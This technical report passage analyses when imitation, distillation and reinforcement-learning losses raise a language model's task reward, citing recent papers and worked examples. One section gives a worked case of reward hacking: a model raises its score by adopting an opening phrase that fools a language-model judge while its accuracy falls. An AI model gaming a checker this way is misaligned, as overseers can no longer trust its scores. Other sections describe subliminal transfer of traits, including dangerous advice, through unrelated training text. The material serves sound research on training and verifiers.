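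Conversely, a helpful first step can lead towards a poor minimum, as in the two-parameter example, even if the loss is calibrated. A straight-line classifier that starts at f(x) = −0.1 labels every input −1 and has an error rate of 50 per cent. One update on half the squared loss, with a step size of 0.1, gives the line 0.165x − 0.09, which classifies every input correctly. The update would also reduce the expected error rate to first order if the model chose labels at random with probabilities that rose smoothly with the score. But if training continues, the model misclassifies x = 1 from the 12th update onward and settles at an error rate of 25 per cent.

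Both problems disappear if D = cL + b, where b and c are constants and c is above zero. As Shen notes, if this relation holds along a step, the decision gain is exactly c times the proxy gain, even for a long step. If it holds for all parameter values, L and D also have the same minima. A smooth loss can't satisfy this relation when the decision risk changes in jumps, as it does for the driver's choice of route.

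## Does imitating good answers raise the task reward?

Imitation raises the task reward if it brings the model's answers close enough to good ones on the inputs it will receive. Until then, a training step that lowers the imitation loss can also lower the reward, because the usual loss gives the most weight to answers to which the model assigns low probability, and it evaluates the model only on text that someone else wrote.

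### How log loss weights answers

Supervised fine-tuning lowers −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gives to a demonstrated answer. If that answer is the only right one, p is also the expected reward on the question. The gradients of the loss and the decision risk are then

∇(−ln p) = −∇p/p

∇(−p) = −∇p

The decision risk weights all questions equally, while log loss multiplies each question's gradient by 1/p. In the two-question model from the first section, this factor was 2 for the easy question and 100 for the hard one, so the shared parameter moved in the hard question's favour.

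The expected reward is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities, while their geometric mean is exp(−L), where L is the mean log loss. The harmful update raised the geometric mean from 0.071 to 0.141 but lowered the arithmetic mean. An arithmetic mean is never below the geometric mean of the same numbers, so the expected reward is at least exp(−L). A loss of 0.1 therefore guarantees a reward of at least 0.90, but the loss of 1.96 after the harmful update guarantees only 0.14.

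The factor 1/p is useful when good answers are very unlikely. If a demonstration has 500 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.99, the whole response has a probability of only 0.7 per cent. The gradient of p is then about 150 times smaller than the gradient of ln p, so a model trained on p directly would hardly change.

The number of attempts the user allows also affects whether the weighting does harm. Pass@N is the chance that at least one of N sampled answers is right. For a single question, it is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance that one sampled answer is right. The table shows two updates to a model that answers an easy question and a hard one.

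| Probabilities (easy, hard) | Mean log loss | Pass@1 | Pass@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.50, 0.01) → (0.40, 0.05) | 2.65 → 1.96 | 0.255 → 0.225 | 0.547 → 0.698 |
| (0.50, 0.10) → (0.99, 0.06) | 1.50 → 1.41 | 0.300 → 0.525 | 0.825 → 0.731 |

Both updates lower the loss. The first is the harmful update described earlier, but it helps a user who can sample ten answers and check them. The second makes the model more confident on a question it would almost always have solved within ten attempts anyway, and less likely to solve the hard one. It could also slow later reinforcement learning on the hard question, because the model would produce fewer right answers to reinforce.

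Most real tasks have many right answers, and log loss rewards only the demonstrated one. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (Zheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's own correct solutions to mathematics problems with an expert's solution. It represents each solution by a compact vector computed from the log-loss gradient at the model's output layer. The cosine similarity with the expert's vector averaged 0.45 for correct solutions that used the expert's method and 0.13 for those that used a different one. A training step on the expert's solution may therefore do little for other valid methods. The comparison covers only six problems and doesn't measure the effect of an actual training step.

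### How errors compound

A demonstration also covers only the situations the demonstrator got into. For a language model, the situation is the prompt plus the response so far. During supervised training, that partial response comes from the demonstration, but in use the model writes it. If the model makes a mistake early, it has to continue from text unlike any it trained on. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use exposure bias.

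Suppose a task has T steps, and in any situation that the demonstrator would reach, the model makes a mistake with probability ε. If it never recovers from a mistake, it fails at step t whenever it has made a mistake by then, which has a probability of 1 − (1 − ε)^t. This is at most tε, so the expected number of failed steps is at most

ε(1 + 2 + … + T) = εT(T + 1)/2

When the model acts alone, its total number of failures grows with the square of the number of steps, T, a result that goes back to Ross and Bagnell's work on imitation learning. On the demonstrator's own path, the expected number of mistakes is only εT, where ε is the chance of a mistake at each step. With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the model would make one mistake on average in a test on demonstrations, but would fail at an average of 37 steps when acting alone.

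If the model gets back on track with probability 0.2 at each step after a mistake, the expected number of failed steps is 4.6, compared with 37 without recovery. Demonstrations without mistakes contain no examples of recovery, so the imitation loss doesn't measure this ability. If an update halves ε from 0.02 to 0.01 but reduces the chance of recovery from 0.5 to zero, the imitation loss falls by half while the expected number of failed steps rises from about 4 to 37.

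### Learning from a teacher on the model's own text

On-policy distillation reduces this mismatch by having the model being trained, the student, write the responses. A second model, the teacher, computes probabilities for the next token at every position, and training moves the student's probabilities towards them. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (Armandpour, Ilhan and colleagues, 2026) lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the language models trained this way.

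The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which at each position equals

K = Σ π(a) ln[π(a)/π_T(a)]

where π is the student's distribution over the next token, π_T is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all tokens a. Training treats the text so far as fixed, so the gradient leaves out how the choice of one token affects the positions that follow.

Moving towards the teacher can still lower the reward, as Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, prove. They define the teacher's preference for a token as

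A(a) = ln[π_T(a)/π(a)]

and the token's value Q(a) as the expected reward if the student picks a and then finishes the response itself. They then move the student a small fraction of the way towards the teacher. This is a tilt towards A, so by the covariance rule the expected reward changes at the rate Cov(A, Q).

The divergence K is the average of −A, so the tilt lowers it at the rate Var(A). The values of A also change, but this doesn't affect the rate because the probabilities still sum to 1. Unless the student already agrees with the teacher, Var(A) is positive and K falls. The reward also falls if Cov(A, Q) is negative.

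For example, suppose the next token commits the student to one of two ways of solving a problem.

| Route | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Preference A | Value Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.916 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.470 | 0.3 |

The two values of A differ by 1.386, so

Var(A) = 0.25 × 1.386² = 0.480

Cov(A, Q) = 0.25 × (−1.386) × 0.3 = −0.104

At the start, the divergence and the reward both fall, at rates of 0.480 and 0.104. If the student copies the teacher's choice of route exactly, the divergence at this token falls to zero, but the expected reward drops from 0.45 to 0.36.

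The teacher's preference for the second route may make sense for the teacher, which might solve the problem 70 per cent of the time by the first route and 90 per cent by the second. The student does worse because it copies the choice without the skill to finish that route. But real training also teaches the student the later tokens, which Xu and colleagues hold fixed in this analysis. If the student learned to finish both routes as well as the teacher, the values would become 0.7 and 0.9, and the same shift would raise the reward at a rate of 0.069. So a step can lower the reward before the student has caught up, even if matching the teacher everywhere would raise it.

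### How often the teacher's advice helps

Armandpour and colleagues measured how well the teacher's advice agrees with the reward at single tokens. They took responses from two small students, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, and had the student continue many times from different candidate tokens at the same position. The share of continuations that ended in a right answer estimates Q. The fastest way to raise the expected reward at that position is to change each token's logit (the score from which the model computes its probability) in proportion to

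π(a)[Q(a) − average Q]

The distillation update has the same form with A in place of Q. Their alignment score is the cosine between the two.

On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, the score averaged +0.027 for the smaller student and +0.026 for the larger, with a standard deviation of about 0.83 to 0.91. The advice was therefore helpful at many tokens and harmful at almost as many. When only two candidate tokens have enough samples, the two updates almost have to either agree or conflict, so the score is close to +1 or −1. If every score were exactly +1 or −1, an average of 0.027 would mean that the advice was helpful at 51.4 per cent of tokens.

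These averages probably understate how useful the teacher is. A cosine does not measure how much the choice of token affects the answer, so a choice between two equally good phrasings counts as much as one that decides the answer. When Armandpour and colleagues gave more weight to tokens where the choice mattered more, the average for the smaller student on BoolQ rose from 0.011 to 0.046 on correct responses and from 0.044 to 0.110 on incorrect ones. Some candidate tokens also had only 20 sampled continuations, so the standard error in Q could be up to 11 percentage points. Random errors of this size would often reverse the sign of the score and pull the average towards zero.

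The advice was more useful on responses that ended in a wrong answer. For the larger student on BoolQ, the average score was 0.058 on incorrect responses and 0.001 on correct ones. The gap was in the same direction for both students on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but for the larger student it was statistically significant only with the weighted average.

A larger teacher was not always better. For the smaller student on BoolQ, the score was 0.016 with a 14-billion-parameter teacher and 0.047 when the teacher was the student itself with a correct solution added to its prompt. For the larger student, the score was highest, at 0.053, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The confidence intervals are wide (about ±0.02 to ±0.035), so the exact rankings are uncertain. Armandpour and colleagues suggest that a student benefits only from reasoning it can follow, which fits the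 two-route example.

Training a model on its own better-informed answers can also fail. Kim and colleagues (2026), cited by Armandpour and colleagues, found that it can make a model express less uncertainty while reasoning, which worsens its performance on unfamiliar problems.

### Using outcomes to weight the advice

If the harm comes from a negative covariance between A and Q, the final result of each response contains useful information, because it is a noisy measurement of Q. Xu and colleagues use it to change how much each piece of advice counts. Let z be +1 if the response was right and −1 if it was wrong. Advice agrees with the outcome if zA is positive, which means that the teacher favours a token in a right answer or disfavours one in a wrong answer. Their method multiplies each A by

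1/(1 + exp(−βzA/ν))

where ν is the median size of A in the response and β sets the strength. It then rescales the results so that their total size stays the same. Advice that conflicts with the outcome still counts, but less.

They distilled a 4-billion-parameter teacher into smaller or equally large students and compared the method with standard on-policy distillation.

| Student and task | Standard | Reweighted | Training runs |
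|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, seven mathematics tests | 42.7% | 46.2% | 3 |
| 4B, seven mathematics tests | 48.4% | 50.8% | 1 |
| 1.7B, two programming tests | 59.6% | 61.2% | 1 |

The first result is the most reliable because its 3.5-point gain is several times the variation between runs (0.4 to 0.6 points). The other two could partly reflect chance.

The outcomes may explain only part of the gain. In one control, Xu and colleagues shuffled the outcomes among responses, so that z no longer described the response it was attached to. Accuracy on the three mathematics tests in this comparison averaged 45.8 per cent with the correct outcomes, 44.1 with shuffled ones and 42.6 with standard distillation. Nearly half of the improvement over standard distillation therefore remained without any information about which responses were right. Reversing the outcomes reduced accuracy to 41.9 per cent. Each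 control was run only once, so these estimates are rough.

In a further control, reweighting only the right responses left accuracy on the seven tests 1.2 points below the full method, and reweighting only the wrong ones left it 2.2 points below. Correcting the teacher's advice therefore seems to matter more on right responses. This agrees with Armandpour and colleagues' finding that the advice is least reliable on those responses.

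### The direction of the divergence

Reverse KL largely undoes the weighting that log loss gives to improbable answers. Its update to the logit of token a is proportional to π(a), so the update almost vanishes if the student rarely picks that token, and the student is slow to learn it. Forward KL swaps the roles of student and teacher, and minimising it is equivalent to minimising log loss on text sampled from the teacher. Its update to the same logit is π_T(a) − π(a). If the student gives a token a probability of 0.001, the teacher gives it 0.3, and one other token has the remaining probability, the forward update to the first token's logit is 0.299 and the reverse update is 0.006.

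In *OC-OPD*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combine the two divergences on the student's own text. They prove that whenever the student's and teacher's distributions differ, some small change to the logits lowers both divergences. On three years of AIME, a mathematics contest, their 1.7-billion-parameter student beat the best competing method they tested by 6.9 points in average accuracy and 11.1 points in pass@32. The larger gain in pass@32 is consistent with forward KL helping the student keep rare but correct approaches. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a higher reward. In the two-route example, moving towards the teacher lowers both divergences and also lowers the reward.

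### When teacher and student start out the same

In one case, a step of imitation can't do harm to first order, whatever text the student trains on. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) proves this, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) restates the central step of the proof. The result requires the teacher and the student to start from the same parameters θ₀.

The teacher takes one small gradient step on some loss L_T, whose gradient at θ₀ is g_T, and reaches θ₀ − εg_T. The student then takes one step to imitate the teacher's outputs on arbitrary inputs. Let f(θ, x) be the model's outputs on input x, and let J be the matrix of their slopes with respect to the parameters at θ₀. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by −εJg_T. If the imitation loss is half the squared difference, averaged over inputs, its gradient at θ₀ is

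E[Jᵀ(εJg_T)] = εE[JᵀJ]g_T

A student step of size η moves the parameters by minus η times this vector. The resulting change in L_T is the inner product of g_T with that movement:

−ηε⟨g_T, E[JᵀJ]g_T⟩ = −ηεE[‖Jg_T‖²]

This can't be positive because an average of squared lengths is never negative. So to first order, the student's step lowers L_T, or leaves it unchanged if the teacher's step didn't change the outputs the student copies. The same argument works if the student minimises a KL divergence, which only adds a positive semidefinite matrix between Jᵀ and J.

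If L_T is the decision risk, this guarantees that imitation doesn't increase that risk to first order. But the proof holds whatever L_T measures, so if the teacher's step trained it to give dangerous advice, imitation pushes the student towards dangerous advice too, even if the training text is unrelated to that advice.

The result depends on the optimiser. If the output is 3x + y, where x and y are the parameters, and g_T = (1, −2), the two gradients have the same directions as in the earlier Adam example, so Adam's first step raises L_T. The guarantee also weakens after many steps. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) derives the same structure for a classifier with extra outputs, and notes that the exact symmetry breaks as the parameters drift and as the teacher learns from other examples.

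### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Language models show this effect. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment, in which a developer prompts a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue sequences of numbers. A student model trained only on those numbers sometimes expresses a fondness for cats as well.

How much of the teacher's change the student picks up depends on whether the copied outputs reflect that change, as the term Jg_T implies. Zhang and Chen trained networks to classify both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, then taught a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started from the same network as the teacher and copied only its digit outputs. A small fully connected network picked up 41 per cent of the teacher's rate of confusion, while convolutional networks, which process an image patch by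 patch, picked up almost none. Wide fully connected networks also picked up less than narrow ones.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the shared start matters. They gave small language models, the teachers, a preference for an animal and trained students on number sequences those teachers generated. They counted a transfer when a student gave the animal a higher probability than every student in a control group. When teacher and student started from the same model, transfer occurred in 97 per cent of runs, and the median increase in those runs was 35.3 percentage points. When the student's initial parameters and the order of its pretraining data both differed from the teacher's, transfer occurred in 19 per cent of runs, with a median increase of 0.8 points. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared start, but the effect is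 far stronger with one.

Researchers disagree about the role of the optimiser. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) conclude that the effect occurs in language models only with an adaptive optimiser such as Adam. But Tang and colleagues obtained it with plain gradient descent at a much higher learning rate, both with LoRA and when training all the weights. This is direct evidence that an adaptive optimiser is not necessary, at least for the 160-million-parameter model they used.

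On-policy distillation also passes the teacher's preferences to the student, even though the student writes the text. Tang and colleagues removed any text that mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or related words, but the teacher's probabilities still favoured the animal at positions where the student had written something else. When they also excluded 43 animal-name tokens from the loss, the transfer shrank sharply but did not disappear.

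## Do reward-weighted and policy-gradient losses raise the task reward?

These losses raise the task reward if the model trains on its own fresh responses, the rewards are true, and the steps are short enough. Under these conditions, the policy-gradient loss has the same gradient as the decision risk at the start of each update. In practice, developers reuse responses, reshape rewards and rely on checkers that make mistakes, and each of these can make the two gradients differ.

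### The policy-gradient identity

The expected reward on a prompt is the sum of π(A | X)·r(X, A) over all responses A. Since ∇π = π∇ln π,

∇J = E[r ∇ln π]

Suppose a developer samples responses from the current policy π₀, keeps them and their rewards fixed, and lowers

L(θ) = −E₀[r(X, A) ln π_θ(A | X)]

where E₀ is the average over inputs and over responses from π₀. At the parameters that produced the responses, the gradient of this loss is −∇J, which is g_D. The calibration scale is therefore 1 and the calibration gap is 0.

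This is the log loss of supervised fine-tuning, applied to the model's own responses and weighted by reward. Log loss multiplies a question's gradient by 1/p, but right answers make up only a share p of the model's samples, so the two factors cancel. In the two-question model, gradient descent therefore no longer gives up accuracy on the easy question to gain accuracy on the hard one. The slope of L along the shared parameter s is +0.043, the same as the slope of D, whereas it was −0.716 for log loss on demonstrations.

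Developers usually subtract a baseline from r, such as the average reward on the same prompt, and call the difference the advantage. Subtracting the baseline reduces noise and leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because E[∇ln π] is zero.

The identity requires the log-probability of the process that generated the response. You et al. train hidden-vector reasoning models, which have no such log-probability because their randomness comes from switching off random parts of the network. The training instead uses a normal distribution fitted to several random passes, so its update follows the gradient of J only under further conditions.

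### A guarantee for steps of any length

If no reward is negative, the same loss also gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on step size. Let J₀ be the expected reward of π₀, and assume that it is positive and that π₀ gives every response some probability. Then

J(θ) = J₀ · E₀[(r/J₀)(π_θ/π₀)]

The weights r/J₀ average to 1, so the expectation is a weighted average of the ratio π_θ/π₀. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a positive quantity is at least the exponential of its average logarithm. The average logarithm here is Λ/J₀, so

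J(θ) ≥ J₀ exp(Λ/J₀) ≥ J₀ + Λ

The decision gain U is therefore at least as large as the proxy gain Λ, so any update that lowers the population loss raises the task reward. In the two-question model, the harmful update would raise the reward-weighted loss by 0.048. Its Λ is thus −0.048, which is below its decision gain of −0.030, consistent with the bound.

When some rewards are negative, as they are after subtracting a baseline, lowering the loss no longer guarantees a higher expected reward. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.5 and two wrong answers with probabilities 0.4 and 0.1, and the reward is +1 for the right answer and −1 for either wrong one. An update that changes these probabilities to 0.45, 0.549 and 0.001 lowers the loss by 0.28, because the rarer wrong answer becomes a hundred times less likely. But the model now gives the right answer 45 per cent of the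 time instead of 50.

The guarantee also doesn't cover a loss computed on a few samples. If a question has two right answers, each with probability 0.3, and the developer samples only one of them, raising its probability to 0.5 lowers the sample loss even if the other drops to 0.05. The probability of a right answer then falls from 0.60 to 0.55. Reusing a large set of responses is less serious, because J stays above J₀ while the loss stays below its starting value, although J can fall from one update to the next.

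### Stale data and token-level weights

Once the model moves away from π₀, its old responses no longer come from the current policy. In theory, a developer can correct for this exactly by multiplying each reward by π_θ/π₀, the probability of the whole response now divided by its probability when sampled. But this ratio is a product over tokens, so if each of 1,000 tokens has become 1 per cent more likely, the ratio is about 21,000. A few responses can therefore dominate the gradient.

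Most methods therefore weight each token by its own ratio. Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, show that this is a first-order approximation to using the product of all the ratios. If the ratio at token t is 1 + δ_t and the δ_t are small, the product is about 1 + Σδ_t. With 1,000 tokens and every δ_t equal to 0.0001, the product is 1.105 and the approximation gives 1.100. With every δ_t equal to 0.01, the product is about 21,000 and the approximation gives 11.

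The token-level approximation can get the sign of the change in reward wrong. Suppose a model chooses metric or imperial units in each of two steps, and its answer is right only if the choices match. It picks metric with probability 0.6 in each step, independently, so it is right 52 per cent of the time. An update raises that probability to 0.9 in the first step and lowers it to 0.4 in the second. The token-level objective predicts a gain of 6 percentage points from the first change and a loss of 4 from the second, for a net gain of 2. Accuracy actually falls by 10 points, to 42 per cent. The second change lowers it by 16 points, not 4, because the model now picks metric more often in the first step. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that token-level weights correct the choice of each token given the text before it, but not the distribution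 of that text.

Responses can be stale even before the first update. Developers usually generate them with one program and compute gradients with another, and small numerical differences between the two change the token probabilities. *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies* (2026) calls the two resulting policies the inference policy and the training policy, and notes that the inference policy's reward should rise because that is the policy users get. According to *Router Drift Control* (2026), making the programs agree numerically removes this source of error but not the staleness from repeated or delayed updates.

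Zheng and colleagues tested these ideas on a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only some of its parts, called experts. A small numerical difference can switch a token to different experts and change its probability sharply. With fresh responses, the basic policy gradient with token-level weights was the most stable method. When they split each batch of responses into several updates, stable training required both clipping (described below) and fixing the choice of experts. They acknowledge that fixing the experts introduces its own bias, because training then improves a slightly different model from the one that chooses its experts freely.

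### Policy-improvement bounds

An identity that Kakade and Langford proved in 2002 gives the exact error of the token-level objective. Let g_t(c) be the change in expected reward if the new policy chooses token t after text c and the old policy writes the rest. Then

J(π_θ) − J(π₀) = Σ E_θ[g_t(c)]

where the sum runs over tokens and E_θ averages over texts that the new policy writes. The token-level objective S is the same sum averaged over the old policy's texts. In the units example, the two sums are −0.10 and +0.02.

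The difference is small if the policies are close. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the classical bound for responses of T tokens and rewards between 0 and 1:

J(π_θ) ≥ J(π₀) + S − 2T(T − 1)ε²

Here ε is the most probability that moves between next tokens after any text, measured as the largest total variation distance between the policies' next-token distributions. Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a training method from 2015, relies on a bound of this kind. The original results cover tasks without a fixed end, where later rewards count less, so they use an effective horizon instead of T. In the units example, ε is 0.3 and the penalty is 0.36, which is three times the actual error and far more than S, so the bound doesn't guarantee that the update raises the task reward.

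For long responses, the penalty becomes too large to be useful. If the KL divergence at each token is at most δ, the penalty for a response of T tokens is at most T(T − 1)δ. With 4,096 tokens and δ = 0.0001, that is 1,677, while the reward can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues derive tighter bounds that reduce the penalty in their example to between 4.1 and 8.2, depending on what the developer knows about the divergences. Even a penalty of 4.1 is too large to guarantee any improvement. The 8.2 penalty is proportional to the divergences, so they would have to be about 800 times smaller to guarantee a gain of one percentage point.

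These bounds depend on the divergence at the worst token, which can be large even when the average is small. Li and colleagues therefore discard a whole response if the divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a limit. This removes unreliable gradients, but the remaining responses are no longer a random sample from π₀, so their average gradient can differ from the gradient of J.

### Clipping

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses clipping to limit how far each token's probability moves, measured by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. With the common limit of 20 per cent, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing to the gradient when its ratio exceeds 1.2, and one with a negative advantage stops when its ratio drops below 0.8. At the first update all ratios are 1, apart from numerical differences between the sampling and training programs, so clipping leaves the gradient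 unchanged. In later updates it removes the contributions of tokens that have passed these limits. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) proves that the covariance rule still holds with clipping under mild conditions.

PPO's clipping doesn't limit large ratios when the advantage is negative. If the generating program gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the training program gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. PPO then multiplies the advantage by the full 900, although the ratio comes only from a numerical error.

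### Normalised advantages

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which many developers use for mathematics and programming, samples K responses to each prompt. It subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that subtracting the mean only scales the expected gradient, by 1 − 1/K. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the relative weights of the prompts. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, it multiplies a prompt's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct response. This factor is 2 for the easy question in the two-question model and 10 for the hard one.

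The table shows how much this matters when the questions share a parameter that raises the hard question's log-odds and lowers the easy one's. In the original model, the first effect was 4.1 times as large as the second. Each update lowers the easy question's log-odds only if this ratio exceeds the update's threshold in the table.

| Update | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Log loss on demonstrations | 0.5 |
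| GRPO, very large groups | 5 |
| GRPO, groups of eight | 18 |
| Gradient of J | 25 |

GRPO is therefore much closer to J than log loss is, but it lowers the expected reward when the ratio is between GRPO's threshold and 25. Small groups bring GRPO closer to J because most groups for the hard question contain no right answer, and a group whose rewards are all equal contributes nothing to the gradient. Many versions of GRPO also divide each response's gradient by the response's length, which changes the weights again.

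### Verifiers that make random errors

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores responses with an automatic checker, such as a program that compares the final answer with a reference or runs code against tests. These checkers make mistakes. Cai and colleagues cite a study of a mathematics dataset in which more than 38 per cent of the responses that a rule-based checker marked wrong were right.

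Let FP be the chance that the checker accepts a wrong response and FN the chance that it rejects a right one. If these rates depend only on correctness, the expected score is FP for a wrong response and 1 − FN for a right one, so

expected proxy reward = FP + (1 − FP − FN)J

With noise rates of 0.1 and 0.2, the expected gradient is multiplied by 0.7 and keeps its direction. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the factor is −0.1, so training lowers J. When the factor is positive, the population proxy loss is an increasing linear function of the decision risk, so any step that lowers the proxy loss also lowers the decision risk, even if the step is long.

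Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, follow this through a whole GRPO run. In their simplest model, the probability p of a wrong response changes at the rate

−η(1 − FP − FN)p²(1 − p)²/σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noisy reward. Without a penalty for leaving the original model, p tends to 0 if the factor is positive and to 1 if it is negative. Noise would therefore affect how fast the model learns, but not where it ends up. With such a penalty, training settles where the penalty balances the reward signal, so a weaker signal generally leaves more wrong answers.

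They tested this by adding random errors to the test results of Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on about 10,000 Python problems. The model solved 12.8 per cent of the validation problems before training. The table shows its accuracy after 1,410 updates, averaged over five runs.

| FP | FN | Factor | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
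| 0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. The runs were too short to show whether noisy and clean training eventually reach the same accuracy. The collapse at a factor of −0.1 is much faster than expected from the equation, since a factor of +0.3 produced gains of only 2 to 3 points. Rad and colleagues suggest that failing models write longer responses that hit the length limit and score zero, which adds more false negatives.

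False positives did more damage than false negatives at the same factor. Rad and colleagues attribute this to their late-training rates, but those rates imply the opposite, since the share of wrong answers should eventually fall as 1/t² without false negatives and only as 1/t with them. Their equation fits the result early in training. When most responses are wrong, false positives create many undeserved rewards, which increase σ and shrink the normalised signal. For a prompt that the model solves 12.8 per cent of the time, the signal is 2.3 times as strong with only false negatives as with only false positives, but this ratio falls to about 1.2 with the groups of eight that they used.

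### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows the error rates, a "backward" correction replaces each score by

(score − FP)/(1 − FP − FN)

With a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate (FN) of 0.2, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so the reward averages 1 for right responses and 0 for wrong ones. A "forward" correction needs only FN. It multiplies the gradient of each accepted response's log-probability by FN and that of each rejected response by FN − 1.

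Cai and colleagues estimated FN by having a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers. Compared with training on the rule-based checker's scores, the forward correction raised average accuracy on six mathematics tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points for each of four models. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 41.1 to 43.1 per cent, while using a language model as the only judge gave 29.6 per cent.

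Both corrections only shift and rescale the score, which doesn't change the direction of the expected gradient. GRPO's normalisation would cancel the corrections, so Cai and colleagues leave out the normalisation when they apply them. Their comparisons with standard GRPO therefore also differ in normalisation, which could account for part of the gain.

A test with uneven errors makes this more likely. The checker accepted 20 per cent of wrong answers and rejected either 5 or 45 per cent of right ones, depending on their format. Uncorrected training lowered average accuracy from 20.3 to 17.6 per cent, while the two corrections raised it to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent. Yet the checker accepted at least 55 per cent of right answers in either format, compared with 20 per cent of wrong ones, so correctness had a positive covariance with the score, and a small exact tilt towards the score would have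 raised accuracy. Changing only the baseline and scale turned the drop in accuracy into a large gain, which suggests that much of the problem came from how GRPO used the scores.

### Errors tied to style

The linear formula fails when a checker's errors depend on something other than correctness that the model can change. For example, Cai and colleagues cite false-positive rates of 35 to 66.8 per cent for language-model judges on wrong answers that begin with a phrase announcing a step-by-step solution.

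Suppose a model uses such an opening in 10 per cent of its responses. It is right 50 per cent of the time without the opening and 40 per cent with it. The judge accepts every right answer and 60 per cent of the wrong answers that have the opening, but rejects all other wrong answers. The average score is then 0.50 without the opening and 0.76 with it. An update that only makes the opening more common raises the proxy reward and lowers accuracy.

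If the model ends up always using the opening, its score rises from 0.53 to 0.76 while its accuracy falls from 49 to 40 per cent. The overall false-positive rate (FP) rises from 7 to 60 per cent and the false-negative rate (FN) is zero, so the factor 1 − FP − FN is positive throughout. A positive factor guarantees a gain in accuracy only if the update changes correctness without changing the mix of styles among right and wrong answers. In Cai and colleagues' analysis, the deviation from this condition appears as a covariance between the checker's errors and the gradient of the response's log-probability.

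Experiments support the distinction. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that RLVR tolerates random errors well. But in controlled arithmetic tests, systematic false positives caused anything from an early plateau to collapse, and the damage depended more on the pattern of errors than on their overall rate. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) finds that collapse can occur when the feature that fools the checker is easy to learn and conflicts with the real task. Systematic false negatives can be less harmful, because the model can learn to avoid formats the checker wrongly rejects.

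### Gains from random rewards

A reward assigned at random has no covariance with correctness, so its expected policy gradient is zero. But according to *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that training with random rewards produced large gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

They attributed the gains to clipping. With a limit of 20 per cent, a token with probability 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping stops it, whereas a token at 0.9 would have to exceed 1 to be clipped. The upper limit therefore never restrains tokens that are already very likely, so random rewards can strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which helps if those tendencies usually lead to right answers.

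*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) accepts that clipping favours likely tokens but argues that the Qwen models that showed the gains had already memorised answers to MATH-500. On newly generated ten-step calculations, random rewards brought no meaningful improvement. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes further experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent gain and sometimes made reasoning worse, and it questions whether clipping provides a useful signal.

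Another experiment, in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), is only indirect evidence against the clipping explanation. It rewarded responses for their format and length, without checking the answers, and still found significant gains with clipping switched off. Unlike random rewards, these can raise accuracy through the ordinary covariance rule if well-formatted responses of a suitable length are more often right.

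Memorisation is the more convincing explanation for most of the MATH-500 gain, because the gain largely disappears on fresh problems. Rad and colleagues' results also support this explanation. With both rates at 0.5, the reward is completely random, and their model gained only 0.6 points on Python problems. Whatever the explanation, the gains are not transfer in this report's sense, because the expected random reward is the same for every policy and the population proxy gain is therefore zero.

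### Adding several rewards together

Developers often train on a weighted sum of rewards, for instance for accuracy, brevity and clarity. The covariance rule then applies to each one separately. If the weights are λ_j, a small tilt towards the sum changes the expected value of reward r_m at the rate

Σ λ_j Cov(r_m, r_j)

The sum includes the reward's own variance, which always helps, and its covariances with the other rewards, which may not. The variance of a right-or-wrong reward is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of a right answer, so it is small for tasks the model rarely solves. Suppose accuracy and brevity have equal weights and a covariance of −0.05. At an accuracy of 50 per cent, the rate is 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20, so accuracy improves. At 5 per cent, it is 0.0475 − 0.05 = −0.0025, so accuracy falls even though it is half of the training objective.

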